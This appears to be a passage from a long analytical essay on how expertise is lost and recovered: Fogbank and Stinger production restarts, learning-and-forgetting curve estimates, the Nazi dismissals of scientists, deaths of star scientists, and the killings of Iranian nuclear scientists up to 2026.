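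The dates support this reading. The new plant started up around the spring of 2006, and NNSA later announced that it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008. Relearning in the full-scale plant took about two years, as the agency had planned before it fell behind. NNSA needed those two years because skills had been lost, but it missed the deadline because the plant was built late. The whole recovery took eight years from the decision to restart, but some of that went on planning, building and arguing about safety rules, which would also have taken time at a plant that had lost its buildings but kept its staff.

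Supporters of new warhead designs cited Fogbank as evidence that refurbishing old warheads could not work for long, since materials and skilled workers keep disappearing. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, drew the opposite lesson from the Los Alamos article, arguing that the restart had needed only some emphasis. That plays down the failure of an emergency effort, but the group is right that a determined organisation got the material back, for a small sum compared with a programme costing about $3 billion.

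### Salvage, retired workers and video cameras

A factory that has lost a skill can sometimes avoid relearning it. During the same years, NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb, which contained a plastic NNSA no longer made. It tried to develop a better plastic, spent $11 million more than planned, and could not make one that kept its shape and worked under all the required conditions. The military then relaxed the requirement that had ruled out the original plastic, and NNSA salvaged what it needed from other B61s it was dismantling. It also had about two-thirds fewer bombs to refurbish than planned. Salvage let the programme finish on time, but it works only while old stock lasts and does not restore the ability to make the material.

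The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, is a case where some of the old workers were still available. Demand jumped in 2022 when the United States sent large numbers to Ukraine. The Pentagon had not bought any for nearly two decades, although the manufacturer, Raytheon, was still making some for a foreign customer. Greg Hayes, Raytheon's chief executive, told investors in April 2022 that some components were no longer sold and that his engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile's seeker.

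Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) reports that the company brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones how to build the missile. It also took old test equipment out of storage and worked from drawings made in the 1970s. Newer methods, such as 3D printing, could have replaced some hand assembly, but Raytheon kept the old process because the changed missile would have needed a lengthy new certification. The Pentagon still did not expect the missiles it had ordered in May 2022 until 2026, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train people.

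That is about four years for the Stinger, which still had its drawings, some of its experts and a little continuing production. Y-12 had few records and hardly any experts, and took about six years from its first pilot work to the opening of its new plant, then two more years. The comparison is loose because the Stinger is a missile with hundreds of bought-in parts and Fogbank is a single material, and because restart dates also depend on budgets. Retired teachers did not make the Stinger restart quick, but they may have made it more likely to work.

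Los Alamos has since tried to record what its staff know before they leave. Gibson (2023), in *You can't download a brain*, writes that 646 employees retired in 2021 and 2022 while 3,353 joined, and that a team at the laboratory now films staff explaining the details of their work. The team's leader gives the example of a machinist with forty years' experience who knows how a part should smell and how the sparks should look. The leader accepts that a film cannot replace practice alongside such a person, but a beginner could at least learn from it to pay attention to the smell. Interviews could not have recorded the Fogbank impurity, however, because experts can describe only what they have noticed.

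### Measuring how fast a factory forgets

Fogbank and the Stinger are single cases, each with its own mishaps. Economists have looked for a general rate of forgetting in the production records of factories that made the same product many times. They start from the learning curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936:

labour per unit = A × experience^(−b)

Here *A* is the labour needed for the first unit, and experience is the number of units built so far. The exponent *b* sets how steeply labour falls. Wright found that the labour needed for an aircraft fell by about a fifth each time cumulative output doubled. Engineers call this an 80% curve, and it corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

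In this version experience can only grow. A factory that built a thousand aircraft and then closed for ten years would restart as if it had closed the night before. To allow for organisational forgetting, economists add a second rule:

this month's experience = *r* × last month's experience + last month's output

The number *r* is the share of experience that survives a month. If *r* is 1, nothing is lost and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve. Researchers cannot observe *r* directly, so they try different values and see which best matches the labour the factory used.

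*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimates how quickly shipyards lost experience in building Liberty ships, the cargo ships that the United States built in huge numbers during the Second World War. They were a nearly ideal case because sixteen yards were building the same basic design at the same time. The study compares each yard's monthly tonnage with the labour and building berths it used, and gives past output less weight as it ages. The best fit came at an *r* of around 0.75, which means that a yard lost about a quarter of its experience every month.

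Liberty shipyards that opened later started out more productive than the first yards had, so some of what the early yards learned must have reached them, perhaps through the design, the tools or experienced managers. Once a yard was running, however, it gained nothing measurable from what the others were learning. The researchers also checked whether worker turnover explained the forgetting and found no clear effect, even though turnover in the wartime yards was very high. This finding may not apply to crafts that take ten years to learn, because the yards had broken the work into simple jobs that newcomers could learn quickly.

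Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used the labour hours for nearly all 250 L-1011 TriStars, wide-bodied airliners that Lockheed built between about 1970 and 1984. Deliveries fell from about forty a year in 1973 and 1974 to fewer than ten in 1978 as demand collapsed. Labour per aircraft fell at first, as the learning curve predicts, and then rose again as production slowed. The ordinary curve cannot produce such a rise, because cumulative output kept growing. Benkard estimated *r*, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.96, which leaves 61% after a year. He also found that experience with the first model only partly carried over to a later, longer-range one.

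An *r* of 0.75 leaves 3% of the experience after a year, while an *r* of 0.96 leaves 61%. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Peter Thompson re-examined the Liberty yards and found that they had lost only a few per cent of their experience a month, much closer to Benkard's rate for the airliner. This weakens the case that the kind of product explains some of the gap.

An earlier study of his suggests why such estimates are fragile. In 2001 he showed that the yards invested far more in equipment during the war than previous researchers had allowed for, and that much of the apparent learning came from this investment. Apparent forgetting can also have other causes. For example, a yard that keeps its workers on the payroll during a slack month will use more labour per ship, which will look like lost experience in the estimates. The estimates of slower forgetting are probably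 more accurate, but even they may include some of this effect.

### A one-year stop, worked through

Suppose a factory has made ten units a month for years. Its experience stops growing when each month's output only replaces what it forgets. Its experience then equals monthly output divided by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of experience it keeps from one month to the next. At an *r* of 0.75 that is 40 units, or four months' work. At 0.96 it is 250 units, or about two years' work.

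If the factory then stops for twelve months and retains 75% of its experience each month, only 0.75^12, or about 3%, remains. That is a little over one unit's worth, so the workers are nearly back to where they were after building their first. On an 80% learning curve, each unit then takes 0.03^(−0.32), or about three times, as much labour as before the stop. With 96% monthly retention, 61% of the experience remains and each unit takes 0.61^(−0.32), or about 1.17 times, as much labour.

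Once production resumes at ten a month, the gap between the factory's experience and its old level shrinks by the factor *r* every month. Labour per unit, as a multiple of its level before the stop, then changes as follows.

| Months after restart | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.04 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

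Under the rule, the factory whose experience fades quickly starts in a much worse state but overtakes the other within six months. Only its last few months of work count, so a few months of new work replace them. The factory whose experience lasts has more to rebuild and rebuilds it slowly, though it never falls far behind.

If forgetting is fast, making ten units a month from the first day would take three times the usual workforce. With only its old number of workers, the factory restarts at a third of its old output, and the low output slows relearning. It reaches about 83% of its old output after six months and 95% after a year. If forgetting is slow, it restarts at 85% and reaches only 90% after a year. By either estimate, a year's closure costs a good deal of money and reduces production, but the factory loses no capability permanently.

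The same curve gives a rough idea of the effect of losing some experts, if we assume that experience is divided evenly among the staff and leaves with them. Losing a tenth of the experience raises labour per unit by about 3%. Losing half raises it by 25%, which the remaining workers recover by building as many units as the lost experience represents. The assumption overstates the damage where colleagues' knowledge overlaps and managers can reassign work, but understates it if a single engineer knows something that everyone else depends on.

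### Slower, or unable to make it at all

Fogbank does not fit the learning curve, which, taken literally, implies that any factory with a little experience can make a product given enough hours. In 2007 the Y-12 staff were making a different material that the warhead could not use, and more hours of the same work would have produced more of that material. They lacked one fact, and extra labour could not supply it unless somebody looked in the right place.

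The formula treats experience as a single quantity, as if any part of it could replace any other. This is close enough for building hulls, because workers who have forgotten a clever way to fit a plate can still fit it clumsily. Customers will also often accept an imperfect result. Some Liberty ships cracked, a few of them in two, but most still carried their cargo. If workers making a material with a tight specification forget one necessary step, however, they produce nothing usable, even if they remember all the others.

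The estimates also come from factories that kept running. No Liberty yard in the data closed for a year and reopened, and Lockheed slowed its line without stopping it. The figures in the table therefore apply a rate measured in slack months to a complete stop. When production stops, the workforce scatters, suppliers stop making the parts, as they did with the Stinger, and the owner may scrap the machines. A rule that experience fades by the same percentage every month doesn't account for these events. A factory might lose very little in its first idle months, while everybody is still on the payroll, and a great deal when it lays them off.

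The formula also does not distinguish between a group that knows its skill has faded and one that does not. A shipyard can tell at once by counting the labour hours. NNSA found out in March 2007, when batches failed inspection. The weapons designers' fear is that without nuclear tests their judgement might decay unnoticed, because there would be no failures to reveal it.

For these reasons the formulas are most useful for estimating how many extra hours a loss will add to making the ordinary products of a running industry. When a process depends on a few exact conditions, it is more useful to ask whether the people restarting it can tell a good result from a bad one. The Fogbank team knew its batches were wrong because it had a specification, and it could search old records for what had been done differently.

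## Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany and scientists who died early

At Lockheed and at the Fogbank plant, people left because the work was shrinking or had stopped, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from losing them. The effect of losing scientists is easier to isolate at German universities in 1933, which stayed open and kept their laboratories while the government removed some of their scientists for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

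On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazis ordered Jewish and "politically unreliable" people out of the civil service, which included university scientists. The order applied to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Some long-serving officials and people bereaved in the First World War were exempt until 1935. Austrian universities had to dismiss such staff too after Germany annexed Austria in 1938. More than 1,000 academics lost their posts at German universities.

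### Dismissals and bombs

Economists usually cannot tell whether good scientists make a department productive or a productive department attracts good scientists. The dismissals help separate the two, because a department's losses depended on how many of its members were Jewish or politically suspect. A few years later, Allied bombers destroyed some science buildings. They flew mostly at night and could not aim precisely, so the damage had little to do with the quality of the science inside. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare the value of scientists with the value of buildings.

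A draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) describes in detail data on the physics, chemistry and mathematics departments of German and Austrian universities in seven separate years between 1926 and 1980. Waldinger listed the scientists in each department and counted their papers in leading journals and the citations to those papers. The scientists the Nazis dismissed had been unusually productive, especially in physics and mathematics.

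| Field | Share of scientists dismissed, 1933–1940 | Their share of papers in top journals before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The losses were very uneven, which is what makes a comparison possible. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians, almost 10% of its chemists and none of its physicists. Waldinger's model, put in words, is:

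output of a department in a given year = (effect of dismissals in that year × share of scientists dismissed) + (effect of bombing in that year × share of buildings destroyed) + the department's usual level + the general level for that year + chance

The department's usual level accounts for lasting differences, such as Göttingen always having been stronger than a small provincial university. The general level for the year accounts for anything that affected every department alike, such as the war. The model estimates the effect of dismissals separately for each year, which shows whether the damage faded.

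Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by only 0.05. A standard deviation is the typical distance between a department's output and the average. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the loss of buildings would move it to the 48th. If effects are proportional to losses, as in the model, a department that lost 60% of its scientists, as Heidelberg's mathematics department did, would fall by about 1.2 standard deviations.

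The bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970 they were slightly ahead of the others, perhaps because they had rebuilt with newer facilities, though this lead was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The departments that had lost scientists to the dismissals were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years later.

Waldinger's result held when he left out East German and Austrian universities, and when he allowed for the post-war occupation zones and for bomb damage to the surrounding city. He found no sign that heavily bombed departments were more likely to lose scientists, a pattern that would have made it hard to separate the effect of those losses from the effect of the bombing.

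He calculated that the affected departments lost 9,576 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980 because of the dismissals, about a third of their output. Bombed departments lost 1,028 papers between 1944 and 1980, or 5.7%. These totals may overstate the national loss, because the method measures how far damaged departments fell behind undamaged ones. If a young chemist avoided a weakened department and took a post at an intact one, the method would count the weakened department's full loss even though Germany had lost nothing. But the estimate would miss any harm that spread evenly to all departments.

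Buildings and equipment may also matter more now than they did then. In *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact*, a summary for general readers, Waldinger (2012) warns that research has since come to rely much more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators. A study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions gives his caution some support. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), scientists who lost specialised equipment in such accidents suffered a substantial and lasting fall in output. An instrument that a group spent years building is harder to replace than a bombed lecture hall, and the old Fogbank plant, with its unnoticed impurity, was more like such an instrument.

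### Weaker appointments for fifty years

Nearly all the dismissed scientists would have retired by 1980, when a physicist who was 35 in 1933 would have been 82. Their absence therefore cannot directly explain why their old departments were still behind then. The dismissed scientists' own 1,181 papers in top journals are also a small fraction of the 9,576 that Waldinger estimated had gone missing.

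Departments declined partly because some became smaller, but mainly because they made weaker appointments for decades. Good scientists want to work near other good scientists, and professors choose their successors. A department that lost its best people therefore attracted less able ones, who attracted others like themselves, and the damage lasted longer than anyone who had been there in 1933. Losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for losing any scientist.

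Waldinger had separately studied the people who remained. Doctoral students did worse because their departments had lost professors, but the established scientists who kept their posts seem to have been no less productive after losing eminent colleagues. This is surprising, since most people who have worked in a university would expect such colleagues to help.

These findings fit together if skill passes mainly through training and recruitment. A doctoral student is still learning to do research and depends on a teacher. A professor already has the necessary skills and may work on a different subject from their colleagues, so losing one of them does little harm. The null result also counts against the idea that experts cannot work without one another's tacit knowledge. If German physicists had constantly needed their dismissed colleagues' unwritten skills, the output of those who stayed should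 have dropped.

### What co-authors lose when a leading scientist dies

Deaths resemble assassinations more closely than dismissals do, and economists have studied them in the American life sciences, where publication and funding records are good. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts from 10,349 elite researchers, selected by citations, funding, patents and prizes. It focuses on the 112 who died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research, and whose deaths were sudden, because then colleagues had no time to prepare. Their average age at death was 57.

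These scientists had written papers with 5,267 colleagues at American medical schools, about 47 each. The study compared nearly every co-author over time with a similar scientist who had worked with a star who was still alive. It weighted each paper by how often scientists cited the journal it appeared in.

After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or about 5% excluding papers they had written with the star. The gap took three or four years to become statistically clear and never closed. The delay makes sense because American research grants typically run for three to five years, and it takes time to use up the star's last ideas. Each co-author lost only the equivalent of two and a half to four weeks' work a year, but across 47 co-authors that adds up to the output of two to four people, on top of the star's own.

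Azoulay and his colleagues then asked what the survivors had lost. If they had lost the dead scientist's skills at the bench, those who had worked with the star most often or most recently should have suffered much more than the rest. They suffered only slightly more, and the difference could easily have been chance. On average, the survivors had not published with the star for nine years. If they had lost a patron, the damage should have been greater where the star had influence over grants, and it was not.

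Only closeness of subject clearly affected how much a co-author lost. The quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost roughly 12% more than the others. Co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, which agrees with Waldinger's null result for colleagues in the same department. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the survivors had lost a source of ideas, and that part of a scientific field can disappear when its leader dies.

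That is a weaker claim than saying the co-authors could no longer do something they had done before. They were faculty members, and more than half had led a major federal grant of their own. The study did not include graduate students or trainees who never got a faculty post, the people most likely to have been learning a technique from the star at the time. The harm was also smaller for more experienced co-authors, and undetectable for those who had finished their degrees at least 25 years before the death. That is roughly what one would expect if people who are still learning lose the most.

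### The outsiders who came in afterwards

The co-authors' losses do not show what happened to the subject they worked on. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a follow-up by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, 185 of them suddenly and 229 after a long illness. The title comes from a remark attributed to Max Planck, who thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die.

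For each paper from the last five years of a star's own laboratory, a search algorithm found other papers on closely similar topics, published by anyone before or after it. Each set counted as a small subfield. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 comparison subfields whose stars were still alive.

After the star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before then, so the rise made up for the whole loss within five years. Total activity in the subfield rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

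The increase came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, rather than from rivals already working there. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions, but they drew on more recent literature from elsewhere and rarely built on the star's own papers. Their work was also disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They had probably stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. The stars are unlikely to have actively kept them out, since only three of the 452 stars sat on federal grant panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. More outsiders came after the deaths of the most eminent scientists, and there are signs that fewer came where the star's collaborators were close-knit or controlled much of the funding.

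The German study measured departments and the American study measured fields, so their results can differ without contradicting each other, as they seem to. In Germany, losing a star made it harder to attract good people, and a department could fall behind for decades while scientists in Munich or California carried on with its subject. The American study followed the subject itself, wherever people worked on it. The outsiders who moved in also already had posts, laboratories and money, so they could change direction without anyone having to appoint them. They wrote no more papers in total than before, so their new work displaced work in other subfields. A field recovers in this way only if trained people in nearby fields are free to move into it.

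Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying the result to every science. Where research needs costly, specialised equipment, whoever controls the equipment is more likely to choose a successor from inside. They found similar effects in subfields that rely heavily on large clinical trials, the closest thing to big science in their data, but there were too few of these subfields to be sure. They also do not know whether the result holds for industrial research.

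### Knowledge that left with the émigrés

Most of the scientists the Nazis dismissed emigrated and found university posts abroad. A small minority stayed in Germany, and most of them died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, found that 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities lost their posts. Twenty-six went to work in the United States and 26 in Britain, and smaller numbers went to Latin America, Turkey, Palestine and other parts of Europe. The researchers used patents to measure the émigrés' effect on American chemistry, because chemists patent more of their work than most scientists do. They looked at 166 technical classes of American patents in which German or Austrian academic chemists had patented, and compared the 60 that included an émigré's patent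 with the 106 that did not.

After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' patent classes than in others. That figure could be misleading if the émigrés had chosen fields that were about to grow. A second analysis was based on the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning around American prospects. This raised the estimate to 71%, which suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising fields. Antisemitic hiring may be the reason. The chemical firm Du Pont turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the estimate fell most after adjusting for growth already under way in each class before the émigrés arrived.

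The increase came from Americans who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established inventors did not become more productive. People who patented jointly with an émigré became especially active after 1940, and their later partners were still producing more patents in the 1950s and 1960s. The émigrés had trained and attracted newcomers, as the stars of German departments had done before 1933.

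The physicists' influence is harder to measure because much of their work was secret. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe all worked on the Manhattan Project, so Germany had helped its future enemy build the first atomic bomb. If they had been killed in 1933, German universities would have been no better off, but Britain and the United States would not have gained their skills or their students.

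### Losing output and losing a capability

These studies counted new papers, citations and patents, and none measured whether anyone could still perform a known technique. A capability can survive a steep fall in new work. A department with weak professors may publish nothing of note for thirty years and still teach its students to synthesise a dye or solve the equations of quantum mechanics, because textbooks explain these things and thousands of other people practise them. The shared standards that Collins calls collective tacit knowledge also remain as long as a community of scientists does.

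Germany lost many of its best physicists and chemists, and its lead in science, but it could still do physics and chemistry. In December 1938, five years after the first dismissals, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that uranium nuclei split. They had worked with the physicist Lise Meitner, who had fled that summer because she was of Jewish origin. Hahn wrote to her in Sweden for help in understanding the result, and she and her nephew worked out the explanation. Berlin still had the chemical skill to make the discovery, but it had lost the physicist who could best interpret it. Patents also suggest that German chemistry survived. German academic chemists who had not emigrated to America took out more than forty American patents in 1934, the year after the purge began. The number of patents fell during and after the war and recovered in the late 1950s.

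Publication counts can also miss a real loss. If the head of the only laboratory able to keep a type of cell alive died, and outsiders then answered the same questions with a newer method that did not need those cells, the 2019 study would record a full recovery even though nobody could grow the cells any more. This is a realistic possibility because the study found that newcomers seldom cited the dead star. The loss might not matter for medicine, since patients need only the answer, but it would matter to someone who needed that particular technique, as the Navy wanted Fogbank rather than a substitute.

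These scientists are also an imperfect comparison for a weapons programme because they were more numerous and worked more openly. About one German chemist in seven lost their post, and the rest worked in dozens of departments that taught much the same things. American life scientists publish their methods, and tens of thousands of them could fill a gap. A secret programme with a few dozen specialists has no such outsiders. Its managers must recruit people who have never seen the work, and the deaths may have frightened candidates away. On the other hand, the goal of such a programme is usually to reproduce something that other countries have already done, which takes less originality than the papers Waldinger counted, so a successor who would never have published in a leading journal may still be able to do the job.

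## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, 2007 to 2026

Iran is the most direct test of whether killing experts can remove a capability, because the killers chose people for what they knew, or seemed to know, about nuclear weapons. The victims also worked in a small, secretive field where few outsiders could replace them. By contrast, the Nazis did not dismiss chemists to stop a particular project, and which American life scientists died early was a matter of chance. The results in Iran are hard to interpret, partly because Iran has always denied wanting the capability.

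Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful and has cited a religious edict against nuclear weapons by Ali Khamenei, its Supreme Leader until 2026. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that Iran had an organised project to develop a nuclear weapon until about 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led the project, called the Amad Plan, and later founded SPND, a defence research organisation that the United States regards as Amad's successor.

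Outsiders disagree about how much weapons work SPND did. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not trying to build a bomb, and the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (*The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, The Korea Times, 2026). On that view, the scientists were at most keeping open Iran's option of building its first bomb.

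### From single killings to open war

Some lists of the killings start with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a physicist who died in January 2007. Iranian officials blamed gas fumes, and later press reports blamed Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The cause of his death remains unresolved.

The next four deaths were plainly killings. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* records that bombs in Tehran killed the physicist Masoud Ali Mohammadi in January 2010, the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari that November, and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant, in January 2012. Gunmen shot the electrical engineer Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. On the day Shahriari died, another bomb injured Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who recovered and ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization from 2011 to 2013. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. An Iranian official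 denied that Rezaeinejad had worked on anything nuclear, while a former UN inspector alleged that he had worked on parts for a warhead.

Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush outside Tehran in November 2020. Israel did not claim the killing, though a senior American official told CNN that Israel was responsible.

The secrecy ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and, in the same hours, killed nine scientists at or near their homes. Israel announced the killings at once and explained their purpose. The dead included Abbasi-Davani and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran the large Islamic Azad University. The United States joined the bombing, and the war lasted twelve days.

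On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the first strikes killed Khamenei and the chairman of SPND. According to Salem and Shalev's *Before winding down the war* (2026), another strike in late March killed SPND's head of research. The same month a town in northern Iran buried Mohammad Reza Kia, a little-known researcher who had been a doctoral candidate until 2017. An Israeli security source told the two reporters that the targets now included libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them". Fighting between Israel and Iran largely stopped in April, but the wider war was still going on in late November.

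### Why the counts differ

Five killings before June 2025, the four of 2010 to 2012 and Fakhrizadeh's, are well documented, with a name, date and place for each. In September 2026 the president of Tehran's Shahid Beheshti University named the same five men, the Iranian journalist Irannejad reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (July 2025) gives a total of six without listing them. The sixth is probably Hosseinpour. Tobey's *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012) also seems to include him, since it counts five people killed or injured in "confirmed or possible" attempts by the end of 2011, one more than the timeline shows.

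The political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark give a figure of ten deaths since 2007 in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), but do not name the ten there. The timeline mentions an aerospace engineer and a geologist who reportedly died of poisoning in 2022. Adding them and Hosseinpour to the five makes eight. Ten may be right on a broad definition, but only five deaths are beyond serious dispute as killings of people whom Iran or its opponents linked to the programme.

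The Israeli military named eleven scientists it had killed in June 2025. *Iran Confirms 14th Nuclear Scientist Killed in Israeli Strike* (Aziz, 2025) reports that Iranian state media had counted fourteen by 21 June, and Kurdistan24's *Iran Confirms Nuclear Scientist's Death Days After Ceasefire* (2025) put the count at fifteen. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reached nineteen by adding eight people named in Iranian media to the Israeli list. It could not link any of the eight to Amad or SPND. They included an antenna specialist, the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and a young AI researcher who died after an explosion in a building opposite his home. Eleven is therefore the best figure for scientists with a documented link to weapons work, and the figure for everyone described as a scientist is between fourteen and nineteen.

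The largest figure, more than 30 researchers killed, is probably a mistake. It comes from Israel Hayom's *Iran attempts to hide surviving nuclear scientists from Israel* (2025). Six weeks earlier, a senior Israeli military official had claimed that Israel killed more than 30 security officials and 11 nuclear scientists (Goller and Landay, *Israel killed 30 Iranian security chiefs and 11 nuclear scientists*, 2025), and somebody may have confused the two groups. The press has named only a few of the scientists who died in 2026, so any total for both wars is a guess.

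### The case that the killings worked

The Institute's report makes the fullest argument that the 2025 killings were different. It concedes that Iran could manage the earlier losses, which came one at a time. Nine of the eleven men on Israel's 2025 list had worked on Amad, and all eleven had been connected with SPND, at least six as senior managers. Six knew about explosives, at least three about computer simulation, and four about measuring the results of component tests. Their average age was 60. Most belonged to the generation that had done the practical work before 2004, and anyone younger would have learned it from them or from documents.

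The Institute also argues that knowledge of the whole programme was harder to replace than knowledge of its parts. Iran's managers divided the work because they feared leaks, so probably only a few people knew how the pieces were meant to fit together. This would be the transactional knowledge that Sims described in American weapons laboratories, but held by far fewer people. The argument is a reasonable guess about how secret programmes work, but the Institute offers no evidence of which Iranians knew what.

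Documents might have made up for some of this. But Israel also bombed a building, apparently SPND's headquarters, that held a copy of the Amad archive in its basement. Israeli agents had already taken some 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Losing both the experts and the files leaves successors worse off than losing only one. The Institute says only that Israel destroyed "a copy", however, and nobody outside Iran knows how many others there are.

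Fear may also keep scientists away from weapons work. During the June war, Israel warned a much larger group of scientists that they would be killed if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. A young physicist invited to join such work would have to consider the risk to his family and whether a colleague might be reporting on him.

Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the dead scientists "basically had everything in their mind" and that losing the whole group had set Iran back "by quite a number of years" (published by Arab News as *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, 2025). Aziz reported another Israeli estimate of two to three years. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, partly supported this view in April 2026, when he told Fox News that Iran would find new managers and scientists but would struggle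 to replace the experience of the old ones.

The average age of 60 is weaker support for this case than it first appears. People of that age have the most experience, but they have also had the longest time to pass it on, and several of the men would have retired within a few years. Because of the killings, Iran lost them sooner and without a handover. How much that harmed Iran depends on how many successors the men had already trained.

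### Deputies, students and the law of 2020

The scientists had probably trained many others. Israeli experts told The Telegraph in August 2025 that Iran had given each key scientist a deputy and organised the work in small teams so it could survive an attack, according to Iran International's *Iran moves surviving nuclear scientists to safe houses* (2025). Ten of the eleven men on the Israeli list had held university posts, five of them as professors at Shahid Beheshti University. Tehranchi alone had supervised dozens of theses.

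The teaching was partly a deliberate effort to preserve expertise. Minutes in the stolen archive show Amad's leaders discussing in August and September 2003 how to shrink and hide the project without losing it. Tehranchi promised that the number of staff would not fall, and called for records of everything done so far. Ali Mohammadi, who was killed by a bomb seven years later, said they should not lose good people. The Institute believes that Abbasi-Davani and his colleagues then built up university courses so that secret projects could recruit from them. That counts against the Institute's own conclusion, because experts who spent twenty years preparing others to replace them are less likely to be irreplaceable.

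Iranian officials naturally say the same. One claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University was more candid, saying that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill. Jordan and Whitlark think that thousands of scientists may remain. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation diplomat, expected the substitutes to come from "maybe the next league down" and to finish the job eventually. His view fits the history of the nuclear states, several of which succeeded without anyone who had built a bomb before. But he was judging from general experience, since he had no more access to Iran's teams than Zarka's other critics did.

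Killing experts can also change what their government wants. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, install better centrifuges and restrict inspections unless Iran got sanctions relief. Enrichment raises the proportion of the type of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations need less than 5 per cent, and a weapon needs roughly 90. Within months Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) takes the law as proof that killing experts does not remove expertise.

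The law is better evidence of Iran's motives than of its knowledge, and it doesn't show how well Fakhrizadeh's successors could do his job. He worked on the weapon, while the people who ran the centrifuges belonged to another organisation and were still alive. Iran had also been expanding enrichment since 2019, after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement, and members of parliament had drafted the law before he was killed. His death seems to have sped up a decision that was already likely.

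The political reaction since 2025 has been stronger. Ynet's *Dead men walking* (2025) reported that the killings had fed calls inside Iran to drop the official position against nuclear weapons, including one from a dead scientist's brother. By July 2026 Khamenei, who had issued the edict against nuclear weapons, was dead. According to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026), Sima Shine, a former head of research at Mossad, told a conference that month that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons "a necessity", but that Iran might still not choose to build one. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran branch of Israeli military intelligence, said that Iran's leaders saw the bomb as their best protection against another attack.

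### Lost knowledge, deterred recruits and destroyed sites

When officials say that the attacks set Iran back by some number of years, they combine three effects. Successors may know less, people may refuse to join the program, and buildings and machines may be gone. Damage to buildings is much easier to observe than a loss of skill.

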